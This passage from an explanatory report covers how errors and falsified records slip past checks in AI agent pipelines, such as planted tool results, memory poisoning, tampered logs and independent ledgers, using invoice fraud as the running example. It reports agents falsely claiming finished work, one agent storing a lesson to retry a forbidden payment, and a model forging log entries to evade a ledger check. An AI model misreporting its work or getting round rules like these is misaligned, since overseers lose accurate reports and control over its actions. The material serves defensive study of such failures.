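| Groundedness | Alarm | Pass | Doesn't read it | Pass |
| Repeated extraction | Alarm | Pass | Doesn't read it | Pass |
| Account against file | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Pass |
| Second model's review | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Pass |

If the extraction step introduces the error, four checks can stop it, because the invoice and the supplier file both still hold the real account number. If the invoice itself is wrong, the groundedness check and the repeated extraction compare the false number with itself, so only the two checks that use the supplier file can stop the payment.

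If the error is only in the supplier file, the same two checks stop a genuine invoice. The alarm doesn't show which record is wrong, so a clerk who trusts the file may assume the invoice has a misprint and pay the account on file. The money then goes to the wrong place even though the checks caught the mismatch. The procedure therefore records the final action as well as the alarms.

When the file and the invoice contain the same false account, none of the checks can stop it.

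The timing of the error matters too. If a fault changed the account number after the last check, on its way to the payment tool, none of the checks in the table would detect the change.

Each test can have three outcomes:

- **Caught:** a check stops the invoice, and staff resolve the problem correctly.
- **Passed:** the pipeline pays the false account.
- **Written into a reference:** the false account ends up in a record that later checks will use.

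An error can end up in a reference even if the pipeline catches it. For example, if an agent updates the supplier file before the checks run, stopping the payment still leaves the false account in the file.

### When a tool returns a wrong result

Tao and Yin (2026) planted errors in the results that agents get from tools, in *When Tools Silently Lie*. Their benchmark, ToxicBench, tests agents that answer questions about tables of data. The tool reads an intact table, and a program changes the result before the agent receives it. In one example, an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the agent receives a result that names Store A, with the same amount and no error message.

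The main test had 118 tasks, of which 58 involved numbers and 60 involved labels, column meanings or retrieved evidence. Tao and Yin ran a GPT model in three agent frameworks, once with intact results and once with altered ones. The last column of the table covers only runs in which the agent received an altered result. It gives the share in which the agent adopted the planted answer without checking it or mentioning a problem.

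| Framework | Right with intact results | Right with altered results | Drop in points | Adopted without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 32 | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 39 | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 26 | 27% |

The drops would probably have been larger if every agent had received an altered result. Between 14 and 26 per cent never did, because they didn't call a tool in a way that triggered the change.

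Other models had the same weakness to different degrees. On a smaller set of 34 numerical tasks, averaged over the three frameworks, success fell from 99 to 49 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and from 99 to 78 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Swapped labels are hard to catch because the number is right. An agent can confirm that $450,000 is positive and within the normal range for a store, but this doesn't show which store earned it. Across nine combinations of model and framework, agents got 59 per cent of tasks right when the program swapped labels. In a similar task, the program attached a correct figure to the control group of an experiment instead of the treatment group. One agent repeated the mistake, but another, which was instructed to check its work, went back to the table and corrected it.

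An invoice pipeline could make the same kind of error by attaching a correct amount to the wrong supplier. The error would pass both the range rule and the arithmetic check. To catch it, a check has to compare the supplier and amount, as a pair, against a record that links them.

### Checking again with the same evidence

Tao and Yin also tested whether telling an agent to verify its answer helps. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the 118 tasks in four ways and altered only the first suitable tool result in each run.

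| Method | Right with altered results |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Two ordinary attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% |
| A second attempt that receives the first answer and must verify it | 90% |
| The same, with a checklist for both attempts | 97% |

Agents given an ordinary second attempt did at least as well as agents instructed to verify. This is probably because the program had usually made its one change by then, so the tools were returning correct results again. An agent that repeated the work would get the right evidence whether or not anyone had told it to be suspicious.

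The scoring software may also have exaggerated the gap between the ordinary second attempt and plain verification. Two people scored both methods' answers to 20 tasks and marked them all correct, but the software had marked only 16 of the verification answers correct.

A more controlled experiment separated the instruction from the evidence, using 24 questions about public data on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. The tool returned each answer in three forms, once as a number and twice as text. With all three intact, the agent answered all 24 questions correctly. When only the number was altered, it still got 20 right because the text contained the correct value. When all three were altered, it got none right.

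The procedure changes a value everywhere it appears at the point of entry. If an invoice shows the account number at the top and again on the payment slip, a test that changes only one will make the pipeline look safer than it is.

Tao and Yin then had the agent retry the 24 questions it had got wrong. In some runs it reviewed the earlier work, and in others it started again without seeing that work. Each run began with a fresh tool result, either correct or altered in the same way as before. Tao and Yin ran every combination twice per question.

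| Second stage | Correct tool result | Altered tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 48 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |
| Review the earlier work | 47 of 48 right | 0 of 48 right |

With correct evidence, the agent failed only once, when it used up its request allowance while paging through the raw data. With altered evidence, it gave the planted number in 94 of the 96 runs. In the other two, it converted the planted number's units twice and got a different wrong answer.

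The agent could still have found the right answers, because the raw rows and other calculations were intact. It could have checked an altered average by dividing a total by a count, for example. But it didn't successfully run any such query in the 96 runs with altered evidence.

In a larger test, the program could alter tool results repeatedly, with a probability of 25 to 100 per cent each time. In 101 of the 1,572 runs examined, the agent adopted the planted answer after making a relevant check. In 78 of those 101 runs, every relevant check returned an altered result, so the agent hadn't necessarily ignored good evidence. In the other 23, at least one check was unaltered, but the software could identify the correct answer in the results of only one of these runs.

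Tao and Yin count a check if the agent does a new calculation or lookup instead of repeating the earlier result. The check doesn't have to use a different source, and none of the ToxicBench tasks offered one. Every check went back to the same tables, so an error in a table would have set a floor like the one the supplier file sets for the furniture company.

### Where the checks sit

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) examines whether the timing of a check matters. Its pipeline has four agents. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a short report, and a reviewer checks the report for consistency without seeing the filings.

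Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the researcher's output across 140 questions. They raised or lowered most amounts by 15 to 40 per cent. In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold changes from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3 per cent rise from the false figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain problems, and the reviewer approves the reasoning.

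False numbers became harder to spot as they moved through the pipeline. GPT-4o, working without the filings, flagged 72.0 per cent of them in the researcher's output but only 50.9 per cent in the final report. Software that compared the numbers with reference values flagged 91.9 per cent at the start and 67.1 per cent at the end.

A second version of the pipeline tested three arrangements of checks.

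| Arrangement | False numbers that survived | Reports free of planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| One check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| A check at each handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that timing matters more than the method of checking, but the checks they compared also differed in whether they could change the report. The checks at each handoff sent corrections to the next agent. The end check could only flag an error, with no later agent to correct it, so the 2.3-point difference from having no check is probably chance.

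The experiment therefore shows that a late warning is useless if nobody acts on it. Late checks can still find errors, since the matching software found two-thirds of them in the final reports of the first experiment. An end check should be much more useful in a payment pipeline, which can hold an invoice at the last step.

Early checks still have an advantage, because it is easier to compare a raw number with its source than to work backwards from a percentage or a sentence. The check on the researcher's output alone flagged 75.4 per cent of the false numbers, and all three handoff checks together flagged 76.9 per cent. The last of the three flagged only 10.7 per cent, but about three-quarters of the false numbers were already gone by then.

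The results also depend on an unusually good reference. In the first experiment, the matching software compared each number with the benchmark's correct answers, the passages supporting them, and the researcher's output from before the errors went in. The handoff checks used the same kind of software with a slightly looser tolerance. A working company doesn't have a copy of its data from before an unknown error. It could compare the extracted data with the invoice at the first handoff, but this would catch only errors introduced during extraction.

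The checks wrongly rejected a number in only 1 of 266 interventions. But in 87 of the 266, the next agent dropped the false number without supplying the right one. These gaps helped lower the reports' quality scores to 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the end-check reports. The scoring model judged only internal consistency and had no access to the right answers, so it could score a smooth report based on a false figure higher than an accurate one with a gap.

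### How errors spread between agents

Many pipelines don't pass work from one agent to the next in a fixed order. *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) studies a system in which specialist agents read from and write to a shared workspace, and a coordinator decides which agent works next. The 32 tasks came with files such as spreadsheets, PDFs, images and recordings. The researchers altered what the agents extracted from these files, for example by swapping columns or changing units, and compared 614 altered runs with clean ones.

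The comparison covered the final answers, which agents and tools the system used and in what order, and whether each tool call succeeded.

| | Same answer as clean run | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Same steps** | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| **Different steps** | 40.3% | 39.9% |

In the 15.3 per cent, the error changed the answer without changing how the agents worked, and the runs cost about the same as clean ones. In one of these runs, a watermark on an image caused the system to leave some fractions out of a list, although the same agents ran in the same order. The opposite happened in another run, where stray symbols in a spreadsheet increased the number of steps from three to nine but didn't change the answer.

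Monitoring that looks for retries, tool failures or high costs can miss runs with a changed answer. An alarm that went off whenever a run's steps differed from those of the clean run would miss 28 per cent of these runs, and half of its alarms would be for runs that ended with the same answer. It would probably do worse in a live pipeline, where there is no clean run to compare with. The study also counts a run as recovered if its answer matches the clean run's, even if the clean run's answer was wrong.

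Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, measured how planted content moves through four agents called the planner, executor, specialist and validator. All four used GPT-4o-mini, with separate instructions and working contexts. Wang gave the planted content only to the planner, so any later agent that showed it must have picked it up from a message, a tool result or the shared registry, which stores tools and their settings.

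| Agent | Runs in which its output showed the planted content, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Planner | 40 |
| Executor | 47 |
| Specialist | 72 |
| Validator | 75 |

In at least 35 of the runs, the content appeared in the validator's output but not in the planner's, so testing only the planner's output would have found nothing wrong. Shared settings are one way this could happen. Wang gives an example in which one agent stores a preferred date format with a shared tool and another agent then gets dates in a format it doesn't expect, while the log shows only a successful tool call.

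Checks at every handoff reduced affected final outputs from 75 to 0. Like those in the Snowball study, these checks relied on references made before the planted content was added. Wang calls this result an upper bound and says the checks work less well with references made afterwards. In a separate experiment on eight models, a fresh copy of the model checked the output without access to the affected context or any reference. This reduced contamination by 20 to 79 per cent, with a median of 36.5 per cent.

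The planted content included preferences and instructions, such as "always recommend Python", as well as false facts, so the growth from 40 to 75 may reflect how agents pass on instructions more than how they pass on wrong data. In another of Wang's tests, GPT-4o-mini never accepted the false facts, which contradicted common knowledge such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Common knowledge would not help a model reject a false account number.

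### Errors that become references

An error can do more damage after it enters a record that later checks rely on. Suppose the furniture company lets an agent update the supplier file from incoming invoices. In March, a thief sends a forged timber invoice, and the agent copies its account number, 48815209, into the file. In April, the same account check passes the thief's next invoice and stops the timber merchant's genuine one.

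A test that ends with the first payment would miss this. So after planting an error, the company should send two more invoices through the same test copy, one genuine and one with the false account.

Agents' own notes can cause the same problem. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an agent's note labels a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user later asks for photos of frangipani, the agent finds the note, cites it and returns the wrong picture. A groundedness check would pass the answer because the note supports it. The researchers found that planted errors did the most harm when no other note contained the correct fact.

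An agent can also turn its own mistake into advice. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a task whose rules forbid using travel certificates to pay for changes to a booking. The system rejects the payment, and the agent concludes that it did the steps in the wrong order. It then stores a lesson to retry the forbidden payment with the steps reordered. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule like this can influence later runs, which the agent then summarises in new notes that repeat the rule.

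A consistency check on new entries can make a store of records less accurate. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied an agent that answers questions from a store of records and adds its answers to the store, from which nothing is deleted. In runs that began with 90 per cent false records, the store usually ended up either almost entirely false or much cleaner than before, because the agent sometimes answered correctly in spite of the records. When the researchers admitted only entries that passed a consistency test, the store ended up 99.3 per cent false with every model, because the test favoured the false majority and blocked the agent's corrections.

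The outcome also depended on how well the model had already learned the fact. In a test with real facts, when all the retrieved records were false, models copied the falsehood 71 per cent of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41 per cent for those they had learned best. Supplier accounts would be among the facts learned least well.

Labelling records by origin helped only when the labels were related to whether the records were true. Adding verified records helped, and the timing mattered more than the number of records. Singh and Pawar, like AWS, recommend checking information before an agent writes it to memory. For a bank account, that check needs a source other than the invoice and the supplier file.

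Cleaning up afterwards takes more than stopping a payment. In *StateWise* (2026), a single wrong record in memory made an agent fail tasks and take unsafe actions when everything else stayed the same. Deleting the record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed. Replacing the record with verified evidence let the agent complete most tasks, with no unsafe actions observed. The furniture company would likewise have to find the timber merchant's real account, put it back in the file, and review every payment that relied on the false one.

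### How far the results carry over

These experiments are good evidence of how errors get past checks, but the percentages depend on the test. Most of the ToxicBench tables have no more than 12 rows, and Tao and Yin chose the tasks to cover different kinds of error, not to match how often each occurs at work. The Snowball study didn't test changes below 5 per cent, which would be harder to spot. Wang's four agents all used one small model. Chen and colleagues say their results don't show how often agents' stores go wrong in practice. Current leading models are more capable than those in most of these tests, so they may notice more problems, but they still can't compare a false account with a true one that they never receive.

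Studies of errors that nobody planted suggest that the general problem is real. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 logs of agents working together and classified the errors in the messages between them. In the largest group, 36.8 per cent of the errors, the next agent treated a wrong or distorted result as true. Another 29.1 per cent were missing information, 27.3 per cent were confusion about what a word or name referred to, and 6.8 per cent were work assigned to an unsuitable agent. Jiang and colleagues traced 394 unplanted failures of their note-taking agent to a source, and 62 per cent began before the agent composed its answer. These logs also come from research systems, so they don't give the error rate of a company's pipeline.

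A company can get more relevant results by planting errors in a copy of its own pipeline, but it has to confirm that each error is the one it intended. Tao and Yin reviewed 3,319 changes that their software had recorded and found problems with 204. The software was supposed to reverse the sign of the answer, but it had changed the first number it found instead.

Even a well-run test measures only how often the checks miss each kind of error. The number of wrong payments also depends on how many errors of each kind arrive:

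wrong payments = sum over kinds of error of (number that arrive × share that the checks miss)

Suppose the furniture company tests its checks with planted errors and finds that they miss 5 per cent of extraction errors and every fraud in which the supplier file and the invoice match. In a month with 200 extraction errors and 2 such frauds, the company would expect to make 12 wrong payments. In a month with 200 extraction errors and 30 such frauds, it would expect to make 40, although the planted-error test would give the same results in both months.

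## Checking the record of what an agent did

Tracing an error through a pipeline requires knowing what each agent did. People usually check the log, but a log can be false or incomplete, like any other record.

### Who writes the log

A program called the harness sends the language model its instructions, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. The harness usually writes the log as well.

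Suppose the furniture company's log contains the payment agent's statement that it confirmed the supplier's account, followed by the result "payment accepted". The agent wrote the statement about its own work, and the harness recorded the result as the payment tool's output. For someone who reads the log a month later, the harness's record is the only evidence that the tool returned this result and that nothing else happened in between.

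### What a seal proves

Some logs carry a seal, a hash or signature showing that nobody has changed the log since it was sealed. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a common design called a hash chain. The software gives each entry *e*ᵢ a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *e*ᵢ)

If somebody edits entry 40, its hash no longer fits. A program can find the break by recalculating the chain from the beginning.

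Someone who controls the whole log could edit entry 40 and then recalculate every later hash. An outsider could detect the edit only with a copy of the latest hash saved beforehand. If that copy still matches the log, it is good evidence that the old entries are unchanged.

But a seal can't show that the entries were true when the harness wrote them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and making the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it recorded the model as claiming that every test had passed, which the model never did. The hash chain verified on all 28 logs. A seal verifies just as reliably on a log that was false from the start as on a true one, so a successful check has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence that the entries were true when written.

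Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks, mostly for coding, to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None did. Thirteen kept no similar record, and three kept a log that the software only adds to. One of those logs had a checksum, but the same software calculated it. A language model read the source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that met the standard. The audit covered only software with public source code, so closed commercial products may differ.

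### Tool calls that went missing

A log can lose information without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding framework, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection message. It did the same when a call contained a setting it didn't accept.

Across 28 runs, GPT-5.5 sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9 per cent) were missing from the logs of 19 runs. Each log looked complete. The harness had refused nearly all of the missing calls, so the logs mostly omitted attempts rather than completed actions. An investigator would still want to know that a payment agent had tried to pay three suppliers at once.

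### What a reader can tell from a log

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could make up for the lack of an outside check. They had five harnesses run 14 programming tasks twice each, then gave the 140 logs to three models. Each model had to name the fault that the agent was trying to fix and quote evidence for its answer. A fixed rule then traced each quotation to its source. A quotation counted as corroborated if it came from anything except the agent's own words. This standard was lenient because it accepted tool output that the harness had recorded.

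The researchers also changed one item in copies of 115 logs and asked the models whether each copy had been altered. Twenty people judged the same copies, with three people judging each one. A smaller group of people named the fault from one log per task.

| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence actually corroborated | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
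|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | – | – | 37% | 10% |

The logs were useful, since no model named the fault in more than 17 per cent of runs when it had only the finished code. But all three models overrated their evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points, so asking a model how well its evidence supports its findings is a poor safeguard.

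The readers were worse at spotting alterations. People noticed about a third of them. Gemini caught the most, but it also flagged two in five of the unaltered logs. A flag from Claude was fairly strong evidence because it multiplied the odds of an alteration by about nine, but the absence of a flag reduced those odds by less than half.

These rates are for careful changes, which would be harder to spot than clumsy ones. The researchers had revised their method until a model that saw both copies side by side could no longer reliably pick the altered one.

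Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 aider logs that were missing a reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the honest logs than of the incomplete ones.

### A ledger outside the harness

The remedy in *Hearsay* is a second record that the harness doesn't write. Every harness has to communicate with the model and act on the computer it runs on, so the researchers put a logging program at both points. It copied every request to the model and every reply, and recorded every process that started and every file that changed on the computer. They kept this record, which they called a ledger, where the harness couldn't write to it.

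Software then compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. If *L* is the set of items in the ledger and *R* the set in the log, then:

- items in *L* but not *R* are things the log left out
- items in *R* but not *L* are things the log made up or changed

The software allows a short list of exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

In the main test, the researchers fixed the rules and exceptions before any of the logs existed. Three harnesses made 84 runs with GPT-5.5, and the researchers altered copies of 66 logs. The comparison detected 64 of the 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 originals. In 15 originals, it correctly reported SWE-agent's dropped tool calls as missing. The researchers later added two more harnesses under the same rules, and the comparison detected 52 of 56 alterations, again with no false alarms. For one of these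 harnesses, they first had to correct how their script read the log's database format.

An earlier test shows why the rules should be set in advance. The software caught 109 of 115 alterations and wrongly flagged only one unaltered log, but the researchers had written some of the exceptions after reading those logs. With only the exceptions chosen beforehand, it would have wrongly flagged 37 unaltered logs. A company that builds a ledger can therefore expect many false alarms until it learns what its own harness normally adds.

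The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to invent entries that would get past the check. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence had occurred, not how many times. In a payment log, a second copy of a real "payment accepted" could hide a failed second payment. A revised check that counts repetitions caught all 50 attempts in a further round, but raised a few false alarms on one harness's logs.

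One of the two alterations missed in the main test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool result of a run. The harness never sent that result back to the model, so the copied messages didn't include it. This gap would matter in a payment pipeline, where the last tool result may be the bank's answer. The ledger would need to record what the payment tool returned as well as what the model received.

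Running the ledger took few resources, adding about a millisecond to each model call and using 2.78 times as much storage as the logs it checked. Making it independent is harder, because whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about any audit log that an organisation keeps on its own systems. In the main test, the company that supplied the model had stored its own copies of all 708 calls, and they matched the ledger exactly.

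### Choosing a second writer

A company may already have records, written by something other than the agent, of the actions it cares about most. The furniture company's bank lists the payments it made, its mail server lists the emails that went out, and its database software can keep a history of changes to the supplier file. The company can compare each list with the agent's log in both directions. A payment on the bank's list but not in the log is an omission. A payment in the log but not on the bank's list either never happened or hasn't gone through yet.

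*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that no one can confirm from a log alone that it is complete. The proof has the same form as the argument about the honest supplier and the thief. Suppose an agent could take a forbidden action and leave it out of the log without changing any record outside its control. The records would then be the same whether or not the agent took the action, so no sound rule could confirm from them that it didn't. Signing the log doesn't help, because leaving out the action changes none of the signed entries.

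Disproving a claim takes less evidence than confirming it. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every external email with an attachment. The claim is false if the mail server lists even one such email that has no match in a complete list of approvals. Confirming the claim requires a complete list of such emails and an approval for each.

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and contains three emails, but the mail server shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Finding out which happened requires another record.

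A system outside the agent's control also needs to record approvals. In the same example, the agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed an email, but the separate server that issues approvals had no approval for it. For the furniture company, such a system would record who approved each payment, with the exact account and amount.

Legal requirements for logs may not settle what an agent did. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to Zhao and colleagues, this duty applies from December 2027 for some uses and from August 2028 for certain products, but Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them.

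### False reports of finished work

The agent's final message is often the only part of the log that anyone reads. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tests how far that message can be trusted. Era by Eon simulates a company's business software, such as its customer database, support tickets and chat. The researchers gave 19 models 41 office tasks, three times each. A gateway between the agent and the simulated software recorded every call and blocked every change. In most tasks, the agent received a clear notice that nothing had changed.

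Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 contained a violation. The most common kind, in 290 runs, was a false claim about what the agent had done or what the records showed. Every model made at least one such claim. In one task, the agent had to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic. The gateway rejected the correction, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent told the clinic that the record was up to date.

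The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into mistakes, so 290 out of 2,304 is not the rate to expect in ordinary work. The false claims are still a warning, because they leave no trace in the data. The allergy record doesn't change, so a check that compares databases can't detect them. The gateway's list of calls exposed them because the agent didn't write it.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports the same problem in simulated customer service. Agents claimed success in 45 per cent of the airline tasks they failed and 47 per cent of the retail ones. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3 per cent. The telecom tasks may differ in other ways, and Advani says more such settings are needed to establish the cause.

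Having another model read the conversation helped little. Given one real success and one false one, the best judge Advani tested would pick the real one about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as a sign that the agent had finished the task.

### Reading back the result

A better test is to check the system itself after the agent reports it is done. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes how to do this when tools are unreliable. For example, a payment tool might send the money and then time out before confirming the payment. If the agent treats the timeout as a failure and tries again, the company pays twice.

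In their method, software reads the system's state before any retry. For a task that records an invoice, it tests whether

(a row exists) and (its invoice number is right) and (its amount is right)

A test that only looked for a row would accept one with the amount missing. The software can also return "unknown", because some databases take a while to show a change. Checking immediately could make a completed payment look as if it never happened.

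The researchers tried this in a small simulation, with 25 runs for each setting. At the highest fault rate, an agent that simply retried left duplicates in 76 per cent of the invoice runs, compared with 20 per cent when the software read the state first. But the retrying agent still passed the final test in 96 per cent of runs, because the test didn't count duplicates. A read-back for a payment should therefore require exactly one payment, of the approved amount, to the approved account.

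The agent's own account shouldn't influence the read-back. *StateAct* (2026) describes a separate checker that receives the original instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages or reasons for thinking it has finished. The checker must find the file or database that the instruction names, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created.

A separate model can catch an agent's false claims using only evidence the agent already had. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82 per cent of the attempts it failed and Codex in 71 per cent. A separate model that saw only the final images the agents had received recognised 70 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 81 per cent of Codex's. It could do so because the images were accurate, unlike the altered tool results that fooled agents in ToxicBench.

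### The 474 deleted files

A read-back can also pass because it tests the wrong property. *What My Checks Missed After an AI Agent Deleted 474 Files* is a first-person account of an agent that tidied a folder of notes. The agent copied the notes' web links into a table and deleted 474 files. The owner of the notes then checked the work:

- The number of deletions matched the agent's report.
- Four files that the agent said it had kept were still there.
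- About eight rows of the table matched the notes they came from.

All these checks passed, but 196 links were missing. The agent's extraction program had taken only the first link from each note, and 90 notes had more than one. The owner found the problem that night, when a separately written program extracted the links again and the table grew from 723 rows to 919. This worked only because a version history still held the deleted files.

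The eight rows happened to come from notes with a single link, which the program handled correctly. Choosing different rows wouldn't have solved the problem, because a missing link has no row in the table. The sample tested whether each link in the table came from the notes, but before deleting the notes, the owner needed to know whether each link in the notes was in the table. These are the same two directions as in the comparison between the ledger and the log.

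A complete check would start from the notes and look for each pair of note and link in the table. Comparing totals isn't enough. In a small exercise in the account, two notes contain the same link. If a program drops one of the two entries, the number of different links stays the same, but the table no longer shows that the second note had the link. Another faulty output has the right number of rows but a wrong link in one of them. Some notes also contain instructions in ordinary prose, and a check on links would not detect their loss.

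The same night, the owner had eight other agents each convert a different code repository to a new format. All eight finished their part and reported success, but none updated the shared tracking document. Checking each agent's result would not have revealed this, because the missing step belonged to the job as a whole.

### What a second writer cannot show

A ledger can prove that a tool gave an answer, but not that the answer was true. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness report a failed software test as a pass, both to the model and in the log. The ledger's copy of the messages then contained the same false result. The other half of the ledger exposed the error because it had recorded the failure code from the test program itself. It caught all 11 false passes and raised no alarm on 14 runs with accurate reports.

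That worked because the test had run on a computer where the ledger recorded activity. If the payment agent looks up the fabric supplier and the supplier file returns account 55208814, the ledger will accurately record the lookup and the answer, but nothing that happens on the company's computers shows who opened the account.

A second writer also can't show whether the task was the right one, or whether the agent's idea of success was what its user wanted. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 programming tasks that an agent had failed and found 35 reports in which the agent had certified its own work. The agent never saw the test that decided whether it passed, so it had to invent its own. A perfect log of such a run would show the agent doing its checks and passing them, even though it had failed the task.

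The fabric invoice would pass every check in this section, even though the money went to the thief. The log is complete and its seal is valid. The bank's list shows exactly one payment, of the approved amount, to the approved account, and the company's approval system shows that a person agreed to it.

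## Obtaining facts from outside the pipeline

To find out whether the fabric invoice is safe to pay, the furniture company has to ask someone or inspect something independent of its records. The claim behind the invoice has several parts, and a different source can settle each one.

| Question | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| Who holds account 55208814? | The bank that opened the account |
| Did the fabric supplier ask for payment there? | The fabric supplier |
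| Did 40 rolls of fabric arrive? | A count at the warehouse |

The bank would answer from its *system of record*, the database an institution treats as authoritative for a given kind of fact. The supplier would give a confirmation, and the count is a physical measurement. Any of these can provide ground truth, as long as the invoice's sender and the agents can't influence the route by which the answer reaches the company.

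### Asking the institution that decides the fact

An institution's own staff and software write its system of record. No source is better for facts that the record itself makes true, such as who holds an account. Company registers show which firms exist. Tax authorities know which tax numbers they have issued, so looking up a supplier's number with the authority can catch a made-up one that passes a checksum.

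The safest way to make such a query is with ordinary software that contacts the institution directly, at an address staff have set in advance, and stores the reply before any agent sees it. If an agent makes the query and passes on the result, the company has only the agent's report of what the register contains.

Banks in the euro area must now answer one of the company's most useful questions, whether a payee's name matches the account number. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires them to offer payers this check, called verification of payee. According to the European Central Bank (ECB), the duty began on 9 October 2025 in the euro area and will apply in other member states from 9 July 2027. Siebrecht notes that the duty covers all credit transfers, although the regulation is mainly about instant ones.

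The check has four steps, which Spain's central bank describes in Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025):

1. The payer starts a transfer, giving the payee's name and account number.
2. The payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the two belong together.
3. The payee's bank answers that they match, nearly match or don't match, or that it can't verify them.
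4. The payer sees the answer and decides whether to go ahead.

If the names nearly match, the payer also sees the name on the account.

Suppose the furniture company and the fabric supplier both bank in the euro area. The company submits the supplier's name with account 55208814. If the thief opened the account under any other name, the check returns "no match", which the company could not have learned from its own records. The supplier file and the invoice still agree, but the thief did not create the bank's record.

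The name also has to come from a trusted source. If the pipeline copies it from the invoice, the thief can print the name of a company he controls, and the bank will truthfully report a match. The paying company should take the name from the signed contract or the company register.

Banks can't charge extra for the check, and the answer comes before the payment goes out, so the main burden is handling mismatches. Many firms trade under a name that differs from the one on their bank account. If this is true of 2 per cent of the company's 10,000 payments, staff will have to look into 200 mismatches in the first month. At five minutes each, that is almost 17 hours of work. The number of mismatches should fall quickly once staff have recorded the correct legal names, but a clerk who has seen 199 harmless mismatches may approve a harmful one without looking into it.

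The check also doesn't help if the payer has opted out of it. Siebrecht points out that payers who aren't consumers may do so, and a company that sends thousands of payments at a time might opt out to avoid delays. A designer should find out whether the finance department has done this. The European Commission's *Clarification of requirements of the Instant Payments Regulation* (2024) collects official answers about how the rules apply.

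Even a matching name doesn't prove that the supplier controls the account. A thief might register a company under the supplier's name in another country, or open an account with stolen identity papers. The bank's record would then have the correct account name but be wrong about who is using the account.

More importantly, the bank doesn't know what the furniture company owes. If a real design firm with an account in its own name bills for work that nobody ordered, the name and account still match. They also match if the genuine fabric supplier delivers 30 rolls and bills for 40. Verification of payee can expose a false account in the supplier file, but it wouldn't flag either of these bills.

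### Asking someone who knows

Auditors have long relied on confirmations, which are answers from people or organisations with their own knowledge of the fact. An auditor writes to a company's bank to test whether the company has the cash shown in its accounts, and to its customers to test whether they owe the company money.

The current American rules are in *AS 2310*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. It applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Most of it concerns who controls the requests and replies. The auditor, not the audited company, must choose which items to confirm, send the requests directly to the people who know, and receive the answers directly from them. If a bank sends its reply to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask the bank to send it again, because the company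 could have changed a reply it forwarded.

The standard lists signs that somebody may have intercepted a reply:

- It comes from a different address from the one the auditor wrote to.
- It doesn't identify the person who answered.
- It doesn't include the original request or anything else that shows what it is answering.

Auditors can use an outside service to carry the messages electronically, but they have to check its protections against tampering and whether the audited company could override them. They must also consider whether the person answering has a motive to mislead. For cash, an auditor may instead look at the balance directly on the bank's secure website.

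The furniture company could apply the same rules to the fabric supplier's new bank details. It should confirm them with the supplier using contact details that are older than any of the requested changes. The Baltimore fraud began with a fake contact form, so a clerk who called the most recent number on file might have reached the thief.

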